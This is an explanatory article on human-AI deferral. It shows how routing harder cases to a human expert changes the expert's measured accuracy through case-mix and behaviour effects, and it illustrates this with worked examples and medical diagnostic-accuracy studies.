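# How human experts' accuracy changes on the difficult cases an AI routes to them

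## Background: dividing cases between a model and a human expert

Many organisations that judge large numbers of similar cases, such as medical scans or social media posts, split the work between a machine-learning model and people. The model decides the cases where its output is reliable enough, and a human expert decides the rest. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the example of content moderation on Facebook and other platforms, where an algorithm filters out easily recognised inappropriate material and human moderators screen what remains.

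In deferral, the model makes no decision on a case and passes it to the expert. The router is the rule that determines which cases the model handles and which it defers; engineers may train it from data or set it by hand. The deferred cases form the deferred set, or the expert's queue, while the full case distribution is all cases as they arrive, before routing. Researchers usually measure an expert's accuracy on the full case distribution, but with a router, the expert sees only the deferred set. That set tends to contain harder cases and a different share of positives, so the expert's accuracy on it may differ from the measured accuracy.

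### Routing in a screening programme

In *An Artificial Intelligence-based Mammography Screening Protocol for Breast Cancer*, Lauritzen, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2022) simulated a breast cancer screening programme in which software did much of the reading. They used the records of 114,421 women screened in Denmark's Capital Region in 2014 and 2015. An AI tool scored each mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast) from 0 to 10 for the risk of cancer. Scans that scored below 5 counted as normal, and no radiologist would read them. Scans above a higher threshold led directly to a recall, in which the programme would call the woman back for further tests. Two radiologists would read the scans in between. The model settled 71,585 scans (62.6%) alone, and the remaining 42,836 formed the deferred set.

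Judging such a protocol requires counts of right and wrong decisions. The radiologists' own results, from the period when they read every scan, were these:

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists recalled the woman | 791 (true positives) | 2,107 (false positives) | 2,898 |
| Radiologists did not recall her | 327 (false negatives) | 111,196 (true negatives) | 111,523 |
| Total | 1,118 | 113,303 | 114,421 |

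Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that the reader calls positive, here 791 of 1,118 (70.8%). Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that the reader calls negative, here 111,196 of 113,303 (98.1%). Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all cases in a set that are truly positive, here 1,118 of 114,421 (just under 1%). The 327 missed cancers were interval cancers, which surfaced between screening rounds. The study also recorded 1,473 long-term cancers but counted them as negative in this calculation, so who counts as truly positive depends partly on how long researchers follow the patients.

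Simple accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, can be misleading when cancer is this rare. The radiologists were right on 97.9% of scans, but a reader who recalled nobody would have been right on 99.0% and found no cancers.

The simulated protocol had a sensitivity of 69.7%, which passed the study's statistical test for being no more than a set margin below the radiologists' sensitivity. Its specificity was 98.6%, and it avoided 529 of the 2,107 false positives. These results measure the combined performance of the model and the radiologists, so they don't show how sensitive or specific the radiologists were on the 42,836 scans in their queue. The radiologists' sensitivity of 70.8% and specificity of 98.1% in the table may not hold for those scans, because both figures come from the full case distribution.

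Some live programmes already route cases similarly. *The Scottish Diabetic Retinopathy Screening programme* (Zachariah, Wykes and Yorston, 2015) describes a national service that photographs the retinas of people with diabetes and grades the images at three levels. At the first level, a computer program that detects microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the retina's blood vessels, does most of the sorting of images into those with disease and those without. Optometrists and nurse practitioners grade at the second level, and ophthalmologists make the final decision on hospital referrals. The software separates screening episodes that are gradable and show no disease from those that require manual grading (Fleming, Mellor and colleagues, 2024, *Deep learning detection of diabetic retinopathy in Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme*). Human graders therefore mainly see the episodes that the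 software did not clear.

In Danish and Swedish breast screening, at least one radiologist still reads every scan. Since November 2021, an AI system in Denmark's Capital Region has selected which scans get one reading and which get two (Radiological Society of North America, *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*). For low-risk scans, the AI is now the first reader and a breast radiologist is the second (slides by Vejborg, 2026). Similarly, in the AI arm of a Swedish randomised trial with more than 100,000 women, one radiologist read each low-risk scan and two read each high-risk scan (ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*). Some proposals would reduce human reading further. A retrospective Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations suggests that AI triage could cut it by about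 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had detected (discussed in Yao and Chae, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*).

### From the reject option to learning to defer

The Danish simulation is an instance of selective prediction, in which the model decides a case when it is confident and defers when it is unsure. The theory goes back to C. K. Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers on classifiers with a reject option, which lets them leave a case undecided. In the standard version, a wrong decision carries a penalty of 1 and every rejection carries the same fixed penalty c. If the model's highest class probability on a case is p, deciding has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so the model should decide when p is at least 1 − c and reject otherwise. With c = 0.25, it rejects every case on which its highest probability is below 0.75. A related approach,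 selective classification, limits the share of cases the model may reject instead of penalizing each rejection. Neither approach models the person who handles the rejected cases.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) extended selective prediction to account for the expert's accuracy and named the approach learning to defer. Its example is a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is very inaccurate on the non-pigmented form. Selective prediction would send all the doubtful cases of that form to the doctor. If the doctor is even less accurate on them than the model, patients would do better if the model decided despite its uncertainty, and deferral would be more useful for illnesses the doctor knows well. Learning to defer therefore trains the model and router on the errors of the whole system, so that a case goes to the expert when the expert is more likely to be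 right. The paper also proved that selective prediction is a special case of learning to defer. If the expert's loss is the same on every case, as with an expert who never errs, the two training objectives coincide for a suitable penalty per deferral.

### The loss and the optimal rule

The formulation that later papers start from is the one Mozannar and Sontag gave:

L(h, r) = E[ I(h(x) ≠ y) · I(r(x) = 0) + I(m ≠ y) · I(r(x) = 1) ]

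Here x denotes the features that the model receives, such as the pixels of a scan, and y denotes the true class, one of K possibilities. The model's answer is h(x) and the expert's answer is m. The router r equals 0 when the case stays with the model and 1 when it goes to the expert. I(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and E denotes the average over the full case distribution and the expert's possible answers. The first term counts the model's errors on the cases that stay with it, the second counts the expert's errors on the deferred cases, and L is the combined error rate of the model and the expert.

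The best rule follows from looking at one x at a time. If the model keeps the case, it should give the most probable class, and its chance of error is then 1 − max P(y = k | x), where the maximum runs over the classes k. If the case goes to the expert, the chance of error is 1 − P(m = y | x). The smaller error wins, so the router should defer when

P(m = y | x) ≥ max P(y = k | x).

In words, defer when the expert's probability of being correct on this case is at least the model's highest class probability.

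Two made-up cases show how the optimal rule differs from selective prediction with a cut-off of 0.75. On one scan, the model's highest probability is 0.80 and the expert has a 0.90 chance of being right, so selective prediction leaves the case with the model while the optimal rule defers it to the expert. On another scan, the figures are 0.60 and 0.55, so selective prediction defers the case while the optimal rule leaves it with the model. Applying the optimal rule therefore requires the expert's accuracy on the case at hand, not just an average over all cases.

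The right-hand side of the inequality also limits what anyone can achieve from x alone. An expert can exceed this limit only with information that x lacks, such as a patient's history. Real models usually fall short of the limit, so an expert has more opportunity to improve on them. For a model that is already built, *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding rule, which is to defer when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least c, the cost of each consultation with the expert.

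Training a router on L directly is hard because the loss counts errors and so gives an optimiser no useful gradient. Mozannar and Sontag replaced it with a smooth substitute that treats "defer" as one more class alongside the K real ones. On each training case, the substitute rewards a high score for the true class and, when the expert was right, for "defer" as well. They proved that the substitute is consistent, meaning that if the model class is flexible enough, its minimiser makes the same decisions as the optimal rule. At the minimum, the scores converted to probabilities are P(y = k | x) / (1 + P(m = y | x)) for class k and P(m = y | x) / (1 + P(m = y | x)) for "defer". The denominators are equal, so picking the larger score is equivalent to applying the inequality above. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) reviews later work that extended the method to several experts, to numerical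 predictions and to populations of experts.

### The fixed-expert assumption

Every step of this derivation assumes that P(m = y | x) depends only on the expert and the case. Let P_r(m = y | x) be the expert's chance of being right on a case with features x while router r is in operation. The standard theory assumes that P_r(m = y | x) is the same for every r, including a router that defers everything. Madras and colleagues state this explicitly, describing the decision-maker in their model as "a fixed, unknown black-box". Mozannar and Sontag make the same assumption through their training data, which consists of triples of features, true class and expert's answer, with the distribution of the expert's answer depending only on the case. Engineers collect these answers before the router exists, because they need them to train it.

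The assumption allows the expert to be better on some cases than on others, so average accuracy on the deferred set can differ from average accuracy on all cases simply because the cases differ. This is the case-mix effect. The assumption excludes the behaviour effect, a change in the expert's chance of being right on the same case. For example, a radiologist who knows that software has already cleared most of the normal scans might recall women more readily or look longer at each image. The chance of reading a given scan correctly would then depend on whether the radiologist was reading all the scans or only those the software had routed. The optimal rule would also become circular, because the router would choose the deferred set using a probability that depends on that set.

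An expert's reliability may vary even without a router. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, observe that most work on learning to defer assumes fixed reliability. They cite a workshop-based study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. This difference relates to time of day rather than routing, but its size, 11 percentage points, suggests that an expert's chance of being right depends on more than the features of the case. A few routers from 2026 model an expert whose reliability changes.

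The same assumption appears in work on AI agents that ask a human mentor for help when they are uncertain. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) define an agent that tends to defer when the mentor's estimated value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value. They model the mentor as a single policy, which may depend on the history of interaction but not on the agent's rule for asking.

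Medical studies usually make this assumption by reusing old readings. *A Deep Learning Model to Triage Screening Mammograms* tested a router by simulation on 26,540 mammograms. In the simulation, radiologists skipped the scans that the model had triaged as cancer free, and every other scan kept the original radiologist's reading. This is replay evaluation, which estimates a human-AI team's performance from expert decisions made before any routing. The original radiologists had read every scan, in a stream where about one woman in a hundred had cancer. If they would have read the same scans differently in a shorter queue with a higher share of suspicious scans, the old readings cannot show the difference. The Danish simulation, also retrospective, has the same limitation.

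## How routing changes an expert's average accuracy

Replay evaluation accounts for the change in which cases the expert sees, but not for any change in how the expert judges them. A short calculation separates these two effects and shows how much each can distort a forecast of the team's performance.

### Splitting the change in two

Let a0(x) be the expert's accuracy on case x without routing, when the expert sees every case, and let a1(x) be their accuracy on the same case with the router in use. In the earlier notation, both are values of P_r(m = y | x), where a0 is the value for a router that defers everything and a1 is the value for the router in use. If E[·] is the average over the full case distribution and E[· | deferred] is the average over the deferred set, then routing changes the expert's average accuracy by E[a1 | deferred] − E[a0].

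Now add and subtract E[a0 | deferred], the accuracy that the expert would have had on the deferred cases in unrouted work:

E[a1 | deferred] − E[a0] = (E[a0 | deferred] − E[a0]) + E[a1 − a0 | deferred]

The part in round brackets is the case-mix effect, and the remaining part is the behaviour effect.

Machine-learning researchers use the same split for a model's loss of accuracy in a new setting. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) separates the loss due to different inputs from the loss due to a different relationship between inputs and outcomes, for example when a model that predicts hospital readmissions moves from one hospital to another. The model stays fixed in that problem, whereas in deferral the expert may change while the relationship between scans and diagnoses stays the same.

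The behaviour effect is an average over deferred cases only, because under routing nobody observes how the expert does on the others. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) point out in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* that accuracy in two settings can be compared only on the kinds of case that occur in both. Every deferred case also belongs to the full case distribution, so the comparison is possible here in principle.

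The split also depends on how finely x describes a case. Suppose x only labels cases as easy or hard, and the router defers the hardest of the hard ones. The expert's accuracy on "hard" cases will fall after routing even if the expert works exactly as before, and the calculation will wrongly count the fall as a behaviour effect. To avoid this, x has to include everything the router uses to choose cases.

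The behaviour effect also excludes changes that would have happened without routing. In a public set of image labels, Mou and colleagues found nine annotators who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. No router was involved, so a0 should be averaged over a normal session to include this kind of decline.

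### The case-mix effect as a covariance

The case-mix effect has a simple formula. Let r(x) equal 1 for a deferred case and 0 otherwise, as before, and let f = E[r] be the deferral rate. The average of a0 over the deferred cases is E[a0 · r] / f. Subtracting E[a0] gives

E[a0 | deferred] − E[a0] = (E[a0 · r] − E[a0] · E[r]) / f = Cov(a0, r) / f,

where the covariance, Cov, measures how far the expert's accuracy and deferral rise and fall together across cases. The effect is negative if the router tends to defer cases on which the expert is less accurate, and zero if deferral is unrelated to the expert's accuracy. It can also be positive, for instance when a router sends a specialist mainly the cases in the specialist's own field. The usual sign depends on whether cases that are hard for models are also hard for experts, and in medicine the size depends partly on how accuracy varies between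 groups of patients.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, uses the same identity for surveys, where r marks the people who respond and the formula gives the error in the survey's average. Meng also rewrites it as a product of three factors, which in the present notation are

ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ.

Here ρ is the correlation between the expert's accuracy and deferral, and σ is the standard deviation of the expert's accuracy across cases. An expert who is equally accurate on every case has σ = 0, so there is no case-mix effect, however selective the router is. The middle factor grows as the router defers fewer cases, from 2 when it defers 20% to about 4.4 when it defers 5%. With σ = 0.08 and ρ = −0.2, the expert's average accuracy would fall by about 3 percentage points at 20% deferral and 7 at 5%.

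### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An organisation has 1,000 cases, of which 800 are easy and 200 are hard, and the accuracies are as follows:

| | Easy cases (800) | Hard cases (200) | All cases (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert in unrouted work | 98% | 77.6% | 93.9% |
| Model | 97% | 72% | 92% |

The expert is more accurate than the model on both kinds of case but has time for only 200. The expert's advantage is 5.6 percentage points on hard cases and 1 point on easy ones, so the router defers all the hard cases and the model decides the easy ones, getting 776 of them right. The number of correct decisions on the hard cases then depends on which accuracy applies:

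| Accuracy applied to the hard cases | Correct out of 200 | Correct out of 1,000, with the model's 776 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's overall average, 93.9% | 188 | 964 |
| Expert's unrouted accuracy on hard cases, 77.6% | 155 | 931 |
| Expert's accuracy on hard cases under routing, 68% | 136 | 912 |
| Model's accuracy on hard cases, 72% | 144 | 920 |

The 68% figure is for a hypothetical case in which routing has made the expert worse on the same hard cases. The expert's average accuracy then falls by 25.9 points, from 93.9% to 68%. The case-mix effect accounts for 16.3 points (93.9 to 77.6) and the behaviour effect for 9.6 (77.6 to 68). The covariance formula gives the same case-mix effect, since Cov(a0, r) is about −0.0326 and dividing it by the deferral rate of 0.2 gives −0.163.

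The expert's overall average accuracy implies that deferral would produce 44 more correct decisions than the model alone. The expert's unrouted accuracy on hard cases implies only 11 more. Once the expert's behaviour changes, deferral produces 8 fewer. The change in behaviour has a smaller effect here than the change in case mix, but it turns a gain into a loss because the expert's advantage on hard cases was only 5.6 points before the behaviour changed.

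### Routers that use a single average

The simplest router assigns the expert a single accuracy for all cases, as several recent models of human-AI teams do. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) simulates security-alert triage with analysts who are 90% accurate on whatever alerts they review. When their capacity rises from 12% of the alerts to all of them, the share of attacks the system detects falls from 97.1% to 88.5%, because the analysts' errors affect every alert. The results at partial capacity would change if analysts were less accurate on the alerts selected for their review than on alerts in general. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which studies a language model that can pass queries to a queue of experts, sets expert accuracy at 100%.

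Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Fail Fast, or Ask*, also assume a perfect expert in their experiments on deferring difficult mathematics problems from a language model to a person. But they add that an organisation choosing a real expert should look at the expert's error rate on the difficult queries, since those are the ones the expert will receive.

Their results include a case-mix effect on speed, in a system where a fast model, Llama 3.1 405B, screened problems for a slower one, DeepSeek R1. Llama took 12.4 seconds per problem on average, and R1 took 89.7. If Llama kept half of the problems away from R1 and R1's average stayed the same, the pair would need about 57 seconds per problem, 36% less than R1 alone. The measured saving was 26% because R1, though unchanged, took longer on average on the problems that reached it.

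A single average can lead to wrong routing decisions as well as wrong forecasts, as the melanoma example illustrated. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) reached the same conclusion for cascades, in which one model passes difficult inputs to a second model that uses more compute. They found that deferring on low confidence alone can fail when the second model is a specialist.

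In the worked example, a router that used the expert's 93.9% average would still pick the hard cases, so with the limit of 200 the mistake doesn't change which cases it defers. Suppose instead that there is no limit, but a consultation is worthwhile only if it raises expected accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. The router would calculate a 21.9-point advantage for the expert on hard cases and defer them all. The expert's real advantage is 5.6 points, even without a behaviour effect, so the model should have kept them.

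Using the expert's average on a past queue instead of the overall average helps only while the router's settings stay the same. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, points out that in a cascade of language models, moving a confidence threshold changes the mix of difficulty at each later stage. If the router in the example deferred 200 easy cases as well as the 200 hard ones, the expert's average on the queue would rise from 77.6% to 87.8% with no change in the expert.

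### Routers that estimate accuracy case by case

A router that estimates a0(x) correctly for each case avoids the error from case mix, because it can average those estimates over whichever cases it defers. In the example, it would predict 155 correct decisions on the hard cases.

A router trained on unrouted records would still misjudge the expert's accuracy if routing changed the expert's behaviour. The expert would get 136 cases right, and the router would keep deferring cases that the model decides better. More unrouted records would not correct this, because they only measure a0, the expert's accuracy without routing. A replay evaluation would repeat the error, reporting 931 correct decisions out of 1,000 when the live system made 912. The router needs a1(x), the expert's accuracy on routed cases, which retraining can change.

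*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment on whether accuracy depends on the mix of cases in the queue. In it, 226 lay participants classified images of galaxies as smooth or non-smooth. Each person saw 150 images that a router had deferred, of which 90%, 50% or 10% were smooth. The smooth images came from the same pool of 135 in all three conditions. Participants classified 62% of them correctly when smooth images were 90% of the queue, 72% when they were half, and 79% when they were 10%. The 62% was significantly lower than the other two figures, but the difference between 72% and 79% was not statistically significant in the main analysis. The participants were not experts and received no feedback, so the effect may differ in size for professionals. Even so, the experiment is direct evidence that a person's accuracy on a given kind of case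 can change with the mix of cases in the queue.

### Positive behaviour effects

The galaxy results also suggest that the behaviour effect can be positive. On these figures, a router that reduced the share of smooth images from 90% to 10% would make people more accurate on the smooth images that remained. Gains on one class can cancel out losses on another, so an average behaviour effect near zero does not prove that the expert is working as before.

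Routing may also improve an expert's average accuracy by reducing their workload. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates experts whose accuracy depends only on how many cases they have handled in a session. In one setting, accuracy starts at 80%, rises to 95% during a short warm-up and then declines towards 50%, with the midpoint of the decline halfway through a full session's workload. Cases the model handles do not tire the expert, so an expert who received a fifth of the cases would finish before most of the decline and be more accurate on average than one who handled them all. The case-mix effect in this simulation is zero, because every case is equally difficult for the expert at a given workload. However, the accuracy curves are assumptions based on research into fatigue, and the paper does not measure how real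 experts respond to routing.

The two effects can work in opposite directions. If routing raised the expert's accuracy on the hard cases in the worked example from 77.6% to 82%, the expert's average would still be 11.9 points below the original 93.9%. A manager who compared only the two averages would see a decline, even though the expert had improved on the hard cases.

### Judging whether deferral helped

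A fall in the expert's average accuracy does not show that deferral was a mistake. Zellinger and Thomson mention a similar error in medicine. If a hospital gives its strongest medication only to its sickest patients, a simple comparison of survival rates will make the medication look harmful. The proper comparison for deferral is between the expert and the model on the same deferred cases.

*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) defines the effect of deferral as the expert's accuracy on the deferred cases minus the model's accuracy on them. Multiplying this difference by the deferral rate gives the improvement in the whole system's accuracy. In the example without a behaviour effect, 5.6 points times 0.2 is 1.12 points, which corresponds to the 11 extra correct decisions.

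The measure was applied to several datasets with recorded human answers. In a set of everyday images, people were 1.9 points more accurate than the model when the system deferred every image, and 26.5 points more accurate on the deferred images when it deferred only 10%. On galaxy images, people were less accurate than the model when the system deferred more than about 30% of cases. The difference was not statistically significant when it deferred 20% or 10%.

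The covariance formula explains how deferral can help even when it lowers the expert's average. Let b(x) be the model's accuracy on case x. If the expert's behaviour does not change, a router's gain in system accuracy over deferring the same number of cases at random is

Cov(a0, r) − Cov(b, r).

In the example, this is −0.0326 − (−0.0400) ≈ 0.0074, or about 7 more correct decisions per 1,000. The hard cases lower the expert's accuracy, but they lower the model's more. Bouchard derives a related result for cascades of language models, averaged over all possible deferral rates.

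Palomba and colleagues assume that the result on one case does not depend on which other cases the system defers, and they leave the influence of deferral on human behaviour to future work. With recorded answers, their measure therefore compares a0 with the model's accuracy. Decisions made under live routing would let it compare a1 (68% in the worked example) with the model's accuracy (72%).

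## Why diagnostic accuracy depends on which patients are examined

Medical researchers have studied the case-mix effect since the 1970s, mostly as the spectrum effect, which is variation in a test's or reader's sensitivity and specificity between groups of patients. Both measures depend on which diseased and non-diseased patients are examined. The diseased patients in one clinic, for example, may be much easier to diagnose than those in another. Clinicians often overlook these differences and treat both measures as fixed properties of a test. They do so because sensitivity describes only the diseased and specificity only the non-diseased, so a change in the ratio between the two groups should affect neither.

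In a 1978 paper, David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein observed that a study can misrepresent how a test will perform in practice if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (2016), Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin trace the phrase "spectrum bias" to that paper, although the phrase does not appear in it. They prefer "spectrum effect" because variation in a test's performance is inherent in testing different groups of people.

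*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) gives an example from ultrasound for blood clots in the leg. In a study that enrolled patients consecutively, emergency clinicians' scans had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. Studies that did not enrol patients consecutively reported a sensitivity of 100% and specificities between 91.8% and 100%. These studies may have left out complex cases, patients who were difficult to scan, or ambiguous results.

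### The Pap smear in two settings

Later authors separate the spectrum effect, a true difference between groups, from spectrum bias, a wrong estimate. This bias usually comes from study design, such as recruiting only clear-cut cases. Elie and Coste (2008) use a more statistical definition in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*. They say a spectrum effect leads to spectrum bias when it also changes the test's likelihood ratios, because a doctor who relies on the overall figures will then miscalculate a patient's chance of disease. The positive likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). Multiplying the odds of disease before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a positive result.

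Elie and Coste applied their framework to 1,781 women in a French study of the Pap smear, a test in which a pathologist examines cervical cells for cancer and precancerous changes. Routine screening accounted for 1,320 of the women, and the other 461 had come to a referral clinic after an abnormal smear. Every woman also had a colposcopy, a magnified examination of the cervix, with a biopsy if it showed anything abnormal. The study used these results to determine who truly had disease.

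Pathologists first read the smears under routine conditions. Two pathologists also read them independently, without knowing the women's histories, and resolved disagreements by consensus. The results were as follows:

| | Screening | Referral clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 5% | 62% |
| Sensitivity, routine reading | 70% | 93% |
| Specificity, routine reading | 94% | 60% |
| Sensitivity, blinded consensus reading | 75% | 89% |
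| Specificity, blinded consensus reading | 92% | 77% |

If a doctor pooled the routine readings from all settings, sensitivity would be about 88% and specificity about 90%, for a positive likelihood ratio just under 9. In the referral clinic, a woman's chance of disease after a positive smear would be 93% based on that ratio, but 79% based on the clinic's own sensitivity and specificity. Age affected the accuracy of the routine readings but did not significantly change the likelihood ratios once the analysis allowed for setting and infection with human papillomavirus, which causes cervical cancer. Under Elie and Coste's definition, age therefore had a spectrum effect without causing spectrum bias.

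Comparing the routine and blinded readings also helps to separate the case-mix effect from the behaviour effect. The routine readings differed between the two settings by 23 percentage points in sensitivity and 34 in specificity, while the blinded readings differed by 14 and 15. Both sets used the same women's smears, so case mix cannot explain why the gap narrowed. Elie and Coste attribute the narrowing to the routine readers' knowledge of each woman's history, though a second reader and a consensus procedure may also have contributed. The differences that remained under blinding are better evidence of how the patients themselves affect accuracy.

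### Sensitivity and specificity as weighted averages

The mechanism behind the spectrum effect fits in two formulas. Let w_s be the share of diseased patients whose disease has severity s, and let Se_s be the reader's sensitivity for disease of that severity. Similarly, let v_t be the share of non-diseased patients who are of kind t, such as people with healthy tissue or people with a harmless cyst, and let Sp_t be the reader's specificity for that kind. Then

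Sensitivity = Σ w_s × Se_s

Specificity = Σ v_t × Sp_t

where each sum runs over all the severities or kinds. A reader whose Se_s and Sp_t never change will still have a different sensitivity and specificity in each clinic if the shares w_s and v_t differ. This is the case-mix effect, calculated separately for positives and negatives. If the categories are fine enough, a change in Se_s or Sp_t is a behaviour effect. Prevalence does not appear in either formula, so it can be related to sensitivity or specificity only through something else that varies with it.

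In this invented example, a reader normally examines 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease. A router then decides most of the obvious cases, both positive and negative, and sends the other 250 patients to the reader.

| Kind of patient | Reader's chance of being right | All patients | Deferred set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced disease | 95% | 60 | 10 |
| Early disease | 60% | 40 | 40 |
| No disease, clearly healthy | 99% | 800 | 100 |
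| No disease, but resembles it | 70% | 100 | 100 |

Over all patients, sensitivity is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 60% = 81%. In the deferred set, it is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 67%. Specificity falls from 95.8% to 84.5% by the same calculation. The reader is as accurate as before on each kind of patient, but a hospital that relied on the 81% figure would expect the reader to find 7 more of the 50 diseased patients in the deferred set than the reader actually would.

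Accuracy varies with severity partly because many diseases are defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale. A person has diabetes, for example, if their true fasting glucose is at least 7.0 mmol/L. A small measurement error can misclassify someone close to the cut-off but will rarely misclassify someone far from it. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated this with two populations in which 20% of people had the disease. When the underlying values followed a single bell curve, many people were close to the cut-off, and the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. When the values formed two well-separated groups, the figures were 98% and 99%. Because the prevalence was the same, the difference came from how many people were near the cut-off.

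### Studies in which human judgement is the test

Human experts, unlike laboratory assays, have expectations about their patients, so studies of human judgement are closer to the situation of an expert who receives cases from an AI. Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009), in *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, compared how well pathologists detected *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that infects the stomach, in tissue samples from Portugal and Mozambique. All the patients had indigestion, and the same experienced pathologists examined both sets of samples under the microscope. A DNA test on the tissue showed who was infected.

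The pathologists detected 100 of 104 infections in the Portuguese samples (96.2%) but only 63 of 95 in the Mozambican ones (66.3%). Prevalence was high in both groups, at 98.1% and 93.1%, so it is unlikely to explain the 30-point difference. Lunet and colleagues suggest that bacterial density explains it instead. Among infections that both methods detected, colonisation was mild in 5.0% of the Portuguese cases and 20.6% of the Mozambican ones, and a pathologist can easily miss small numbers of bacteria. The difference in sensitivity remained when the researchers excluded patients who reported earlier treatment.

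The study cannot show that severity explains the whole difference, because the pathologists could not grade the infections they missed. If all the missed infections were mild, the pathologists found 5 of 9 mild infections in the Portuguese samples and 13 of 45 in the Mozambican ones. Nine cases are too few to establish whether their sensitivity for mild infections differed between the two sets. They also examined the sets in different periods, so a change in how they worked may have contributed to the difference.

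In *Identifying Types of Drug Intoxication*, Bigelow, Bickel and Roache (1985) controlled the severity of intoxication in a laboratory study of drug-recognition examiners, who are police officers trained to identify drug intoxication from a physical examination and an interview. The researchers gave 80 volunteers either a placebo or one of seven active treatments: low and high doses of amphetamine, diazepam and marijuana, and a single dose of the barbiturate secobarbital. Four examiners from the Los Angeles Police Department, who did not know what each volunteer had taken, then each spent up to 20 minutes with every volunteer. This produced 40 judgements per treatment.

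The examiners' detection rate ranged from 12.5% for the low dose of amphetamine to 95% for secobarbital. Kane (2013), in *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation*, notes that they were worse at identifying the lower dose of every drug the study tested at two doses. According to *Drug Recognition Program* (Willoughby, 1989), a US Department of Justice guide for police forces, the examiners judged only about a third of the volunteers on the weaker marijuana to be impaired.

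Across all seven active treatments, the examiners judged the volunteer intoxicated in 155 of 280 cases, or 55%. Each treatment counts equally toward that percentage because the researchers gave each one to ten volunteers. If more volunteers had received high doses, the percentage would have been higher even if the examiners were no more skilled. However, dose is an imperfect measure of severity, and Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that some people on the lower doses may not have been intoxicated at all.

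The examiners wrongly judged someone on a placebo to be intoxicated in only 2 of 40 cases. But the volunteers were healthy young men, and Kane points out that the study had screened them for their ability to pass a sobriety test. The study included no older, ill or badly coordinated people, who might look intoxicated when sober. In the formula, all the weight was therefore on the non-diseased (here, sober) people who were easiest to recognise.

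### Removing the intermediate cases

Studies that recruit clearly ill patients and clearly healthy controls leave out the people in between. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a doctor considering a test for bacterial infections. A study of 40 hospital patients with an infection and 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic reports a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. If 10% of the doctor's own patients have an infection, a positive result would be right 78% of the time. A second study, in the general population, reports a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. With these figures, a positive result would be right only half the time.

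Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021) measured the effect directly in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*. They tested blood samples from 856 residents of Tirschenreuth, a district in Germany, for antibodies to the virus that causes COVID-19. To establish who was truly positive, they measured how well each sample neutralised an engineered virus carrying the coronavirus's spike protein. They then removed the 241 samples with intermediate neutralisation values and recalculated each antibody test's accuracy on the remaining 615. They weighted the calculations to represent the full study of 4,185 people.

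| Antibody test | Sensitivity, all samples | Sensitivity, intermediate samples removed | Specificity, all samples | Specificity, intermediate samples removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YHLO | 85.3% | 95.9% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| In-house test for IgG antibodies | 89.2% | 98.2% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| Roche N | 93.9% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Roche S | 97.2% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 100% |

Both calculations used the same tests and drew on the same blood samples, so the higher sensitivities came entirely from leaving some samples out. These sensitivities were close to those the tests' developers had reported. Specificity hardly changed because it was already almost perfect.

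A router does the opposite and sends the expert the intermediate cases. The YHLO test's 85.3% sensitivity is an average over clear and intermediate positives, so its sensitivity on the intermediate ones alone must have been lower. An expert's sensitivity would fall in the same way if the cases the model is uncertain about were also difficult for the expert. The comparison is imperfect because Einhauser and colleagues selected samples by their true neutralisation values, whereas a router has only the model's score. A router will therefore send the expert some easy cases and leave some difficult ones to the model.

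Leaving out doubtful cases can also inflate the accuracy of the model that does the routing. Pavlou and colleagues report that developers commonly first validate deep-learning systems in radiology on clearly ill patients and clearly healthy controls. They recommend counting indeterminate results as errors instead of excluding them. In a meta-analysis of CT scans of the coronary arteries, counting them as errors gave an area under the curve (a measure of how well a test ranks diseased above healthy patients) of 0.93, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 for other ways of handling them.

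### Accuracy in settings with more or less disease

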